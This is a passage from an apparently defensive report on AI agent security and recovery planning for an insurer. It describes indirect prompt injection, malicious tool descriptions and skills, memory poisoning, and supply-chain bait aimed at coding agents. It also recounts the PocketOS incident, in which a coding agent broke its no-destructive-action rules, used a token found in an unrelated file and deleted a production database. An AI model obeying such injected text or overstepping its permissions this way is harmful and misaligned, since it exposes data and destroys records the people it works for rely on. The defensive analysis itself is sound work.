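*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models from 2025. The share of successful attempts ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers regard these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for.

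Even if each injection attempt is unlikely to succeed, repeated attempts can make a success likely. If each attempt had a 0.5 per cent chance and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 150 would be 1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰, or about 53 per cent. An insurer should therefore choose a resistant model and also plan for a successful injection.

### Tool servers and the Model Context Protocol

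A tool server is a program that offers agents tools, such as a search of policy records. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers. The server sends the agent a description of each tool and the inputs it takes, the agent sends a request, and the server returns a result.

A tool's description and its results both enter the model's input, so whoever runs the tool's server can put text there. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious server can extract data through instructions hidden in its tool descriptions. The agent may not have to use the malicious tool, because models usually receive all the descriptions before choosing a tool. Text in the description of a postcode checker could therefore affect how the agent uses its email tool.

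*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that MCP servers declare the format of their inputs and outputs but not what system access they need. A server described as a file search tool could also run any program on the machine, and the protocol has no way to detect or prevent this. The insurer therefore has to limit the server's access, for instance by running it in an isolated environment that contains only the folder it is supposed to search. If another company runs the server, the insurer can control only the data and credentials it sends to that server.

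One existing tool, MCPShield, records a hash of each server's configuration and detects later changes. This does not help if the server was already malicious when the insurer approved it.

### Downloadable skills

A skill is an add-on that teaches an agent to do a particular job. It usually combines written instructions with program code, so a malicious one can mislead the model, attack the computer or both. According to Bhardwaj, in February 2026 developers could publish a skill on the marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, without a review, a signature or a statement of what it needed to access. The skill then ran with all the agent's privileges.

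Bhardwaj cites two large scans of skills from several marketplaces. One covered 42,447 skills and found at least one security weakness in 26.1 per cent, though about 13 per cent of the scanner's warnings were false alarms. The other covered 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 (0.16 per cent) as malicious. The scans measured different things, although Bhardwaj treats the second as support for the first. A weakness may be an honest author's mistake, so the first scan's figure does not show how many skills were written to cause harm.

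A single marketplace can also be much worse than the average across marketplaces. In early 2026 the security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then on OpenClaw's marketplace, or 12 per cent. All but six came from one campaign to install password-stealing software.

Scanners help but miss some malicious skills. Bhardwaj's tool checks whether a skill can reach anything beyond what it declares. In a test on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, it raised no false alarms, but its overall score implies that it missed 20 of the malicious ones. Declarations don't rule out misuse either, since a skill that declares that it sends email can send it to a thief. An insurer should treat skills like downloaded models and let its agents use only those that someone has reviewed and copied to an internal store.

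### Machine accounts and the Salesloft Drift theft

Agents usually work through machine accounts, which belong to software instead of a person. Many of these accounts use OAuth, a standard that lets one service access another without knowing the user's password. An administrator approves the connection once, and the service receives an access token. It may also receive a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens for months without further approval. This lets an agent work overnight unattended, but a thief who steals the refresh token could use it to keep access in the same way.

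Drift is an AI chat agent that many companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that connected Drift to customers' other systems, often Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. According to Salesloft's account, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, intruders got into the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, downloaded code and added a guest user. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account.

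*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruders used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys. By the latest account, the exports ran from 8 to 18 August. The theft did not involve a flaw in Salesforce, which accepted the requests because the tokens were valid. The tokens also worked without Drift's model, so the intruders did not have to trick it.

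The damage spread so widely because one supplier held many organisations' tokens. A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* said that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025), though fewer may have lost data.

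Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect the two services but did not mention the token theft. A customer who followed it would have locked the intruders out without learning of the intrusion. Salesloft also indicated at first that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. Google corrected this on 28 August, because the intruders had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google accounts. It told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen.

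Passwords that a thief has found using a stolen token still work after the token is cancelled. Customer-service records often contain passwords that people typed into messages, so Larsen and colleagues advised victims to search their records for such secrets and replace them. The intruders deleted some traces of their searches, but Salesforce's logs survived and could be used to determine what they had taken.

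An insurer can reduce this kind of loss by limiting what each token allows. A website chat tool that only adds new customers to a list does not need a token that can export every complaint. The insurer also needs to know which services each agent connects to, since on 28 August Drift's customers had to find all their connections at once.

### Memory that outlasts the conversation

Many agents keep notes from one session and consult them in later ones. The notes might record that a handler likes short summaries or that a certain repairer always sends two invoices. If a prompt injection gets into these notes, it can affect work on claims unrelated to the document it came from.

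*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the preference might forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its input.

The attack works only if the agent stores the false note, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured these steps separately, using documents that contained a false memory about the user. GPT-5.5 stored the memory up to 99.8 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it in only 15 of 200 tests designed to trigger a later action by the agent. Once a model had retrieved a false memory, it took the attacker's action in 60 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Keeping false memories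 out is therefore much better than relying on the model to ignore them later.

Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems with an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna. They added a single injection to one tool result, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The table shows how often the injection led the agent to take the action the attacker wanted in at least one later session.

| Memory system | Simple injection | Injection tuned to the memory system | Memory that already held about 50 ordinary conversations |
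|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46 per cent | 71 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Graphiti | 25 per cent | 30 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Letta | 17 per cent | 51 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Mem0 | 15 per cent | 40 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Memora | 39 per cent | 67 per cent | 45 per cent |

Older memories compete with the injected one for a place in the model's input, which helps explain the lower figures in the last column. Those runs also mixed tasks from several fields, so the column is not strictly comparable with the others. The memory system matters too. Graphiti stored some version of the injection almost every time, but its searches, which return short facts instead of the full text, often left the injection out.

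Deleting the original bad note may not be enough to clean a poisoned memory. When an agent acts on the note, it may record what it did, and that record stays in memory and looks like a precedent. With tuned injections, between 37 and 63 per cent of the later sessions that retrieved poisoned material retrieved at least one such record, depending on the system. As with a poisoned model, the better repair is to restore a copy from before the attack.

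Companies have already tried to plant memories in AI assistants for profit. Microsoft (2026) found links that open an assistant with a pre-written prompt, which can include an instruction to remember a particular company as a good source. TechNadu's *Poisoning of AI Buttons for Recommendations Rise as Attackers Hide Instructions* reports that Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Microsoft reports that the attempts varied in effectiveness.

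According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), ordinary defences against prompt injection only partly protect agents' memory. The claims desk could keep separate notes for each claim, so that a false note from one claimant never reaches another's file. It could also hold notes that apply to every claim until a handler approves them.

### Agents that install software: the PromptMink campaign

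The insurer's programmers may also use an agent, perhaps to maintain the converter. Many coding agents search package indexes for software that suits their task, according to CSO Online's *Supply-chain attacks take aim at your AI coding agents* (2026). An attacker can then get code into a company by leading an agent to choose it.

*Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign called PromptMink that used two kinds of package. The bait packages offered useful functions for cryptocurrency software and contained no malicious code, and their documentation advertised how well they worked. Each depended on many other packages, as most software does, and a few of those stole passwords and keys from the user's machine. Later versions also gave the attackers remote access.

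This division between bait and malicious packages allowed the campaign to continue. On 7 October 2025, npm, the main package index for JavaScript, removed one of the malicious packages. The attackers published the same code under a new name that day and updated a bait package to use it. The bait package kept its history and still looked reputable. Pezo, of ReversingLabs, counted 60 packages, with more than 300 versions in total, over seven months and attributes them to a North Korean group.

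On 28 February 2026, a change that listed Claude Opus as co-author added one of the bait packages to a cryptocurrency trading agent. In January, another agent had written on a forum for AI agents that the same package had a function it needed. Pezo infers that coding agents were probably the real targets, based on the documentation and the number of packages.

The inference is plausible, but two cases don't establish it. Enthusiastic documentation can also persuade people, and the co-author line does not show whether Claude or the programmer picked the package. Unlike ordinary fraudsters, the attackers could test their documentation on the same models their victims used and rewrite it until it worked.

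A filter for prompt injection would probably miss documentation like this, because it can describe a package that seems to fit the task without giving the agent any instructions. The three-day delay that would have blocked both LiteLLM attacks would not have blocked the package that npm removed in October, because that package had been available since at least 25 September, when ReversingLabs detected it.

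Models also invent plausible package names. A researcher registered one such name on npm and found that 237 code repositories had downloaded the package, according to daily.dev. An attacker could have registered the name first and put malware in the package. Security agencies recommend that agents install only packages from an approved list and that a person approve each addition. That person should also check the new package's dependencies, because in the PromptMink case the bait package itself was clean.

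### Is least privilege enough?

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. The claim that this is enough to make agents safe depends on three premises:

1. An agent can do harm only through its own permissions.
2. The organisation can work out in advance which permissions the task needs.
3. Permissions that are acceptable separately are also acceptable together.

If all three are true, an attacker who takes control of an agent cannot do the organisation serious harm. Narrow permissions help. If the desk's agent cannot edit bank details, the line of white type on the invoice fails even if the agent tries to follow it.

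The first premise leaves out the people who rely on the agent. A handler approves payments after reading the agent's summary. If an injection changes the summary, the attacker can use the handler's permissions as well as the agent's.

The second premise is hard to satisfy because organisations often use an agent when they can't list the steps in advance. They may be tempted to grant wide permissions so that the agent never gets stuck. In *AgentRiskBOM*, an inventory format for agents, Dutta and Moharir (2026) examined 13 open-source agents and found that seven combined high independence with high-risk tools. They treat this as a reason to review those seven first, not as proof that the agents are unsafe.

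The third premise is false because actions that are routine on their own can do harm in combination. Kurakin and colleagues repeat an example from earlier research in which an administrator's routine jobs of listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals together amount to a ransomware attack. At the claims desk, the agent may need permission to read medical reports and to email claimants. With both permissions, it can send one person's medical report to somebody else, but the insurer cannot remove either without stopping part of the work.

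The insurer can still make the combination less dangerous. The email tool could send messages only to the address on the claim that the agent has open. The insurer could also have a separate model with no tools read the attachments, and let it pass on only a date, an amount and an invoice number. A claimant could still lie about the amount, but the model could not pass on an instruction about bank details.

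Defenders of least privilege can reply that an organisation doesn't have to foresee every bad combination. It can make the agent's actions reversible where possible and have a person approve the consequential ones. A wrong claim status then takes a few minutes to correct, because the claims system keeps the old value. A handler must approve a change of bank details, and the organisation then holds the payment for another day in case the claimant or the plumber objects.

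This is a good answer for most of what the claims desk does, but its value depends on what the approver sees. In 34 of the 41 scenarios in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also met conditions such as showing no sign of the attack. Thousands of attacks succeeded, so an agent's summary that shows no problem is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. The approval screen should take the old and new bank details directly from the claims system and show the original invoice beside them. The handler should confirm the change by calling a phone number the insurer already had, because the number on the invoice may also be false.

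At one minute each, 400 approvals would take a handler six hours and forty minutes, and most people would no longer be reading the requests carefully by the afternoon. So the insurer has to reserve approval for actions that could do serious damage, including changes to the agent's own permissions, skills and shared memory. If it let the agent make payments below £200 without approval, it would also need a daily limit on the total, because a hundred of them could cost almost £20,000.

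Some actions cannot be undone. A backup cannot retrieve a medical report that has been sent to a stranger, and Drift's customers could not make their records secret again by cancelling tokens. Such actions need a firm limit or prior approval.

Staff can reverse an agent's action only if they know it was wrong. If a planted memory has affected the agent for three weeks, the claims system may still hold the old value of every field, but staff have to separate the bad changes from thousands of good ones, and handlers have since based other work on some of them. If the log records which documents and memories were in the model's input at each change, staff can start with the changes made when the planted memory was in the input.

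## Recovery dependencies and backups that fail together

An agent's log is a recovery dependency because staff need it to undo the agent's changes. It is not an operating dependency, meaning something the operation needs while it runs normally, because on an ordinary day no claim would be late without it. Secrets storage is both, since the claims desk needs the stored keys every day and engineers need them to rebuild the desk.

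A chatbot that answers most customers' questions about their cover on the insurer's website may be only an operating dependency. If it stops, the phone queue grows, but engineers can restore the claims desk without it and leave the chatbot until last.

A runbook assistant is the opposite case. It is a model that searches the written instructions for restoring a system (the runbook) and suggests the next step. It may sit idle for a year, and no customer would notice if it broke. But when the vector database fails, an engineer who has never restored it by hand may be unable to start without the assistant. If the assistant searches that same database, the two form a circular dependency, so the insurer should also keep the runbooks as ordinary files. Hugging Face discovered a recovery dependency during an intrusion, when hosted models refused to analyse the intruder's code.

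### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a credential did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. This required a token for Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete production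 data. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules both barred the agent from taking destructive steps unless someone asked. When Crane questioned it, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is plausible, but the agent composed it after the event, so it is weaker evidence than the request itself.

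Railway kept each volume's backups on the volume itself. Railway's *Backups* warns that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy PocketOS could still restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe payment records, all of which had survived because they were stored outside Railway. Stripe kept billing some recent customers who were missing from PocketOS's database.

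The deletion took place on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane, writing the next day, places it on Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, and AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* gives the same date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls Sunday 26 April the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday. Leib seems to have counted from the day of Crane's post.

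The often-repeated figure of 30 hours also comes from that post and is the time that had passed when Crane wrote it. PocketOS was by then running again on the old copy, but with large gaps. Leib reports that Crane announced the recovery of the missing data on Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows a message about the recovery dated Monday 27 April, possibly because of a time difference. The firm was thus without three months of records for about two days.

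Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Crane had publicly appealed to Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, so most of the delay came from getting the case to somebody who could act on it.

Railway had copies that PocketOS did not know about. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer, and that the deletion had only made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable. Crane had little reason to expect this. On 13 April, a Railway employee told another customer who had lost a volume through the same kind of request that the deletion was permanent (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). PocketOS could not have relied on the disaster backups in a recovery plan, because it had no procedure for requesting them and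 no promised restore time.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one that works only in a single project and environment. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it access to the whole account. A token limited to staging would probably have stopped the deletion, but one limited to production might not have, because Crane's domain job needed a limit on what the token could do, not only on where it worked.

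Railway's dashboard already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes the extension of this option to deletions requested by programs, and the company now delays the deletion of backups too. But if an agent deletes a volume at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the 48 hours end on Sunday, before most offices reopen.

### Keeping a copy out of reach

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components that were supposed to back each other up. One request could remove both PocketOS's database and the backups that appeared to protect it. Moving the backups to a second volume would not have been enough, because the same token covered the entire account.

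| Where the backup is | Someone deletes the database's volume | Someone misuses an account-wide token | The hosting company goes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same volume | Lost | Lost | Out of reach |
| On another volume in the same account | Safe | Can be lost | Out of reach |
| In a separate account at the same company | Safe | Safe | Out of reach |
| At another company | Safe | Safe | Available |

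The last two rows are correct only if the backup has its own credentials and the agent cannot read them. If an employee leaves those credentials in a file on the machine where the agent works, the separate account offers no more protection than a second volume.

A backup must also be restorable outside the environment it came from. Railway's own backups can be restored only into the same project and environment. After an intrusion, an insurer may want to rebuild in a new account that the intruder has never entered, but it could not restore a backup with that restriction there.

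Older backups are useful when a fault goes unnoticed. Railway can keep daily backups for six days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. If the claims desk discovered that a claimant had planted a false note in the agent's memory three weeks ago, all the daily backups would contain the note. If the insurer also kept weekly backups, it would still have a copy from before the note was planted.

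### How often AI services fail

An insurer can back up its own database but not a model it rents, so it depends on the provider to keep the model running. The available figures suggest that interruptions have become more common.

Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. It analyzed American reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot and counted "high-signal disruption days", when a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. The total rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini 7, Copilot 3 and ChatGPT 2.

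The method makes a fast-growing service look worse. As nocode.tech explains, Ookla took each service's median daily reports over the full study period, 471 days from January 2025. If a service received 100 reports a day for the first 300 days, then gained many users and received 1,100 a day for the rest, its median would be 100. Each of the last 171 days would then count as a disruption even if the service had become no less reliable. Claude was growing quickly, and it averaged 2,830 reports a day in March 2026, three times February's average. The method makes a service that always attracts many reports look better, which may help explain why ChatGPT had only two disruption days despite some of the largest spikes.

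Downdetector also records what users notice, so a usage limit can look like an outage. Each day with a problem counts once, however long the problem lasted. The figures are good evidence that users ran into trouble more often, but they do not show that the services became eight or nine times less reliable.

Providers' own records give a better idea of how long incidents last. Five Claude incidents between 16 July and 3 September 2026 lasted 12 to 13 hours in total, or about 1 per cent of the period. This total is based on times in Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), IsDown's copy of a later notice, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), and Pulsetic's archived status pages for 25 July, 13 August and 24 August. The list may be incomplete, in which case the true figure is higher, but a customer may have lost less because many requests succeeded during these incidents.

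### The outages of 3 September 2026

A customer whose provider fails can switch to another if that one is working. On the morning of 3 September, three large providers had trouble at the same time. The table gives the times in UTC and each company's stated cause.

| Service | Start | End | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:07 | An outage at a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
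| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 14:43 | 15:17 for the first fault, 16:55 for later errors | A routing error |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculates that all three had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, from 14:43 to 16:16. This assumes ChatGPT was failing throughout. But according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI had applied a fix for the routing error at about 15:17, and its status page later recorded another period of errors. The companies' statements therefore clearly establish 34 minutes of overlap, and the rest depends on when the later errors began. Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026) shows OpenAI's incident open continuously from 14:58 to 16:55.

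Claude and Grok may have failed for the same reason. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of those partners. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing in which Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two data centres, Colossus and Colossus II.

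Even so, neither company has confirmed the connection. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* reports that SpaceX rented out the first site because it did not work well for Grok, so the two services may run in different buildings. Claude's outage was also recorded seven minutes before Grok's, though companies often notice a fault some time after it starts. A shared cause in Memphis is the most likely explanation for the two outages, but the evidence does not prove it.

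ChatGPT has no known link to Memphis. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* found no sign of a failure at Amazon, Microsoft, Google or the network company Cloudflare that could have affected all three. It mentions speculation that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT in large numbers. Something similar may have happened in June 2024, when Claude and the AI search service Perplexity went down after ChatGPT failed. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) attributes Perplexity's trouble to a surge in requests. If a surge contributed on 3 September, customers' fallback plans helped spread the failure.

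A customer of Anthropic could hardly have known how much of its service depended on a competitor's building in Tennessee. According to the same filing, either side can end the rental agreement on 90 days' notice. An insurer that wants two independent providers therefore has to ask where each one runs its models, and ask again periodically, because the answer can change within a contract year.

### When the model does not come back

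A provider may also retire a model, which, unlike an outage, is permanent. Model versions change quickly. Crane described Claude Opus 4.6 as Anthropic's flagship in April 2026, and by September Anthropic was also running Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Providers normally announce retirements in advance, so customers can prepare to switch models, but they are more likely to overlook the effect on their backups. If the claims desk restores its settings from nine months ago, they may name a model the provider no longer offers, and the insurer has no copy because it never had the weights.

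Losing an embedding model would do more damage. Even an intact vector database would be useless for searching, because nobody could turn a new question into numbers comparable with the stored embeddings. The claims desk avoids this by running its own copy of the embedding model, which it needs to back up together with the database.

Governments can also cut customers off from a supplier. According to anintent, citing Fortune, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, and Anthropic sued to reverse the decision. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

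Such a designation can keep a supplier out of defence work while its service runs normally for everyone else. A company that used Claude under a Pentagon contract could have had to replace it even if no status page showed an error. The company could not have known how long it would need the replacement, because Anthropic's lawsuit might have overturned the decision. Staff who can tolerate a fallback for three hours may not accept it for a year, so an insurer should judge its fallback model as a possible permanent replacement.

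### Does a second provider give redundancy?

The usual remedy is to sign up with a second provider. Suppose each provider is down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down at once 0.01 per cent of the time (0.01 × 0.01), or about 53 minutes a year.

The calculation changes if some failures have a common cause. Let *q* be the fraction of time that each provider is down and *b* the share of that downtime with a cause that affects both. Then:

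both down ≈ *bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)²

The first term is the share of time when the common cause disables both providers. It is not squared because one event is enough. The second term is the share of time when both providers have separate faults at once, and it is squared because two events must coincide. If *q* is 1 per cent and *b* is 0.1, the first term is 0.1 per cent and the second is 0.9 per cent squared, or 0.0081 per cent, for a total of about 0.11 per cent.

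| Share of downtime with a common cause | Both providers down | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 per cent | 53 minutes |
| 1 per cent | 0.02 per cent | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 10 per cent | 0.11 per cent | 9 hours 28 minutes |
| 50 per cent | 0.50 per cent | 44 hours |

An overlap of a tenth makes the double failure about eleven times as common as it would be if the two providers failed independently. A third provider would hardly help if the same cause affected it too. All three would still be down 0.1 per cent of the time, only about 40 minutes a year less than with two.

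Nobody outside the companies knows what share of Claude's incident time overlaps with ChatGPT failures. In the five Claude incidents from July to September, ChatGPT was failing at the same time for at most 93 minutes, or about an eighth of the total incident time. That is probably too high as a general estimate, because the period was chosen to end on the day of the overlap. The count also omits any Claude incidents missing from the list. It suggests only that a tenth is a reasonable planning assumption.

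The second provider is still well worth having because it cuts the time without a model from 88 hours a year to nine and a half, but promising the board 53 minutes would be a mistake.

The common cause may also be inside the insurer. Requests to both providers pass through the same gateway, so the insurer can use neither when the gateway fails. If the gateway is down for 0.2 per cent of the time, it causes more lost hours than simultaneous failures of both providers. Malware like that in the LiteLLM releases could steal the keys to every provider at once, and the insurer would then have to cancel all the keys. Outages at large cloud companies are another shared cause. Amazon's outage on 20 October 2025 produced more than 315,000 reports in the United States, and Ookla identifies such outages as a significant source of problems for AI services.

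### What switching costs

The formula also assumes that the switch always works. If it fails one time in ten, the desk loses almost eight more hours a year, nearly as much as it loses when both providers fail. The gateway can translate a request into another provider's format, but it cannot ensure that the new model does the job equally well.

The first difficulty is the prompts, the instructions that developers write for a model. The insurer may have spent months adjusting the claims agent's prompt until the model stopped confusing storm damage with escape of water. A second model may misread the same prompt differently. Developers therefore need a separate version for each model and have to update both when the claims rules change.

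If the insurer had rented its embedding model from the failed provider, staff would have to embed every passage again with another model, which they could do only if the insurer still had the text. At 50 passages a second, embedding 200,000 would take over an hour. The insurer could instead keep a second set of embeddings ready, but this would require more storage and create another copy of sensitive data to protect.

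Models also use tools differently. When an invoice has no date, one model may refer the question to a handler while another fills in today's date. Their resistance to attack varies even more. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon withstood prompt injection far better than GLM-5.3. An insurer that switched from Gemini 4 Argon to GLM-5.3 during an outage would be much easier to attack until it switched back, and attackers could tell when because outages are public. The fallback agent should therefore have fewer permissions. For example, it could read claims and draft summaries but leave all changes to handlers.

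Good results from the first model are weak evidence of how the second will perform, so the insurer has to test both. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, recommends a set of tests for each model that a system might use, and warns that a second model adds complexity and expense. To avoid this, it suggests renting the same model from another host, since prompts and tool behaviour should then carry over almost unchanged. This protects against a failure at one host, but both hosts would lose the model if its developer retired it or a government restricted its use.

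Ticong recommends removing the main model from a workflow for a while to test whether employees can finish the same task. They should not have to request access, rewrite prompts or wait for an engineer. The claims desk could run this test on a quiet afternoon. The test should include real volumes, because an account that normally handles ten requests a day may have a low usage limit. It should also include a claim with a medical report, since the insurer may not have permission to send such data to the second provider.

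A model on the insurer's own machines avoids most of these suppliers. A provider cannot switch it off, and an order that ends access to a hosted service does not delete a downloaded model, though it may make the model illegal to use. But the insurer must own or reserve suitable hardware, and a smaller model may be good enough for only part of the work, such as extracting dates and amounts from invoices while handlers decide the claims.

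### Falling back to people

During the September outages, the University of Iowa posted a notice listing Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini as failing and advised users to try again shortly or use alternative tools for critical tasks. When all three fail at once, many tasks can only be done by hand.

Whether people can do that depends on the volume. Suppose the claims desk receives 50 claims an hour. Handlers and the agent together can process 60, and handlers alone can process 30. A three-hour outage leaves 60 claims waiting. Once the agent returns, the desk can clear only ten of those an hour on top of new claims, so it needs six hours to catch up. If the agent never returns, the desk falls 160 claims further behind every eight-hour day, and the insurer has to hire people or accept fewer customers.

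Handlers can reduce the harm by taking the most urgent claims first. A claim from a family with water coming through the ceiling should come before one for a lost suitcase. Somebody has to write the rule for this in advance, because the agent normally sorts the queue and handlers may never have sorted it themselves.

They also need the information that the agent usually finds for them. Thoughtworks suggests falling back on keyword search when an AI search fails. The desk could keep its policy wordings and guidelines in a plain folder that any handler can open, and practise using it a few times a year so that new staff know where to look.

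Records of current work are harder to replace. The car-rental firms had staff, cars and customers on that Saturday in April, but no list of who had booked what. If PocketOS had emailed each firm its bookings for the next few days every evening, most firms could have given customers their cars. The insurer could likewise save a nightly list of open claims, including phone numbers and any payments due, and store it with another company under credentials the agent has never had.

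## What an inventory should record

PocketOS lost its database partly because nobody there knew what one of its tokens could do. Drift's customers had to find every service they had connected to it while intruders might still have had access. An inventory lets people look up such facts before an incident.

### Four kinds of record

People use "inventory" for several different records. An asset list names what an organisation owns or runs. A bill of materials lists what is inside one version of one product. For ordinary software this is a software bill of materials (SBOM), and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and data. A dependency map shows what each system needs to work, and a supplier register lists contracts and what each supplier provides.

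| Record | Example from the claims desk | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Asset list | The claims technology team runs a vector database. | The packages inside it and the services it needs |
| Bill of materials | Version 3.4 of the converter contains a certain PDF library. | Which machines ran version 3.4, and when |
| Dependency map | The agent needs the gateway, which needs secrets storage. | Exact versions, and who to call |
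| Register of suppliers | A provider runs the language model under a contract that ends in June 2027. | Free downloads, such as the embedding model |

The insurer can keep these records in separate places if every record uses the same name for the same component. If a database is listed as "claims search" in the asset list and "vector store 2" on the map, an engineer dealing with an incident may not realise that both names refer to the same database.

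### Three questions an inventory must answer

A long inventory is not necessarily a useful one. Its owner can test it with three questions:

1. Which systems loaded a given component between two times?
2. What could someone reach with a given stolen credential?
3. What must exist before a given service can run?

In March 2026, LiteLLM's users had to find out which of their machines had installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC on one day. A list of current software can't show this, because a machine may have installed the malicious release at 11:00 and replaced it with a clean one at 15:00. The inventory therefore has to record when every version was installed and removed on each machine, including packages installed as dependencies. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency published with 17 partner agencies,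 sets a good standard for completeness, which is that readers should be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw does not affect them if the flawed component is missing from the list.

To find out what a thief could reach, the insurer starts with the stolen credential and lists the systems it opens. It then lists the credentials stored on those systems, the systems those open, and so on until nothing new turns up. Suppose the thief has the ingestion pipeline's token, which lets the pipeline write to the vector database. If the pipeline may also run programs on the database's machine, and that machine holds a key to the backups, the thief can delete the backups. The insurer can see this only if the inventory records what each credential permits and where it is stored.

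The insurer traces a service's dependencies in much the same way. The agent depends on the gateway, the vector database and the claims system. The gateway depends on secrets storage, which depends on the identity service. If a chain leads back to a component already in it, the dependency is circular. The same map later helps engineers decide what to restore first.

The insurer needs the answers quickly, and an hour is a reasonable limit. In the second LiteLLM attack, in October 2026, the attacker was trying stolen cloud credentials within four and a half hours of the malicious release. The insurer can test itself every few months by picking a package, a token and a service at random and timing the answers.

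### Fields for each component

The table lists what the insurer should record, based on the three questions. The fields in the first row apply to every component, and the other rows add to them.

| Component | To trace what loaded it | To limit a theft | To run it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any component | Exact version, hash, source, times in service | Owner, and the credentials it holds | What it needs, backup location, rebuild time, manual substitute |
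| Data pipeline | Converter versions, origin of each batch of data | Where it can read and write | Location of the original files |
| Downloaded model | Publisher, base model, hash of every file | Other secrets on the same machine | Loading software and hardware |
| Hosted model | Provider, region, and the version the provider reports | Scope and spending limit of each key | A second model, and prompts tested with it |
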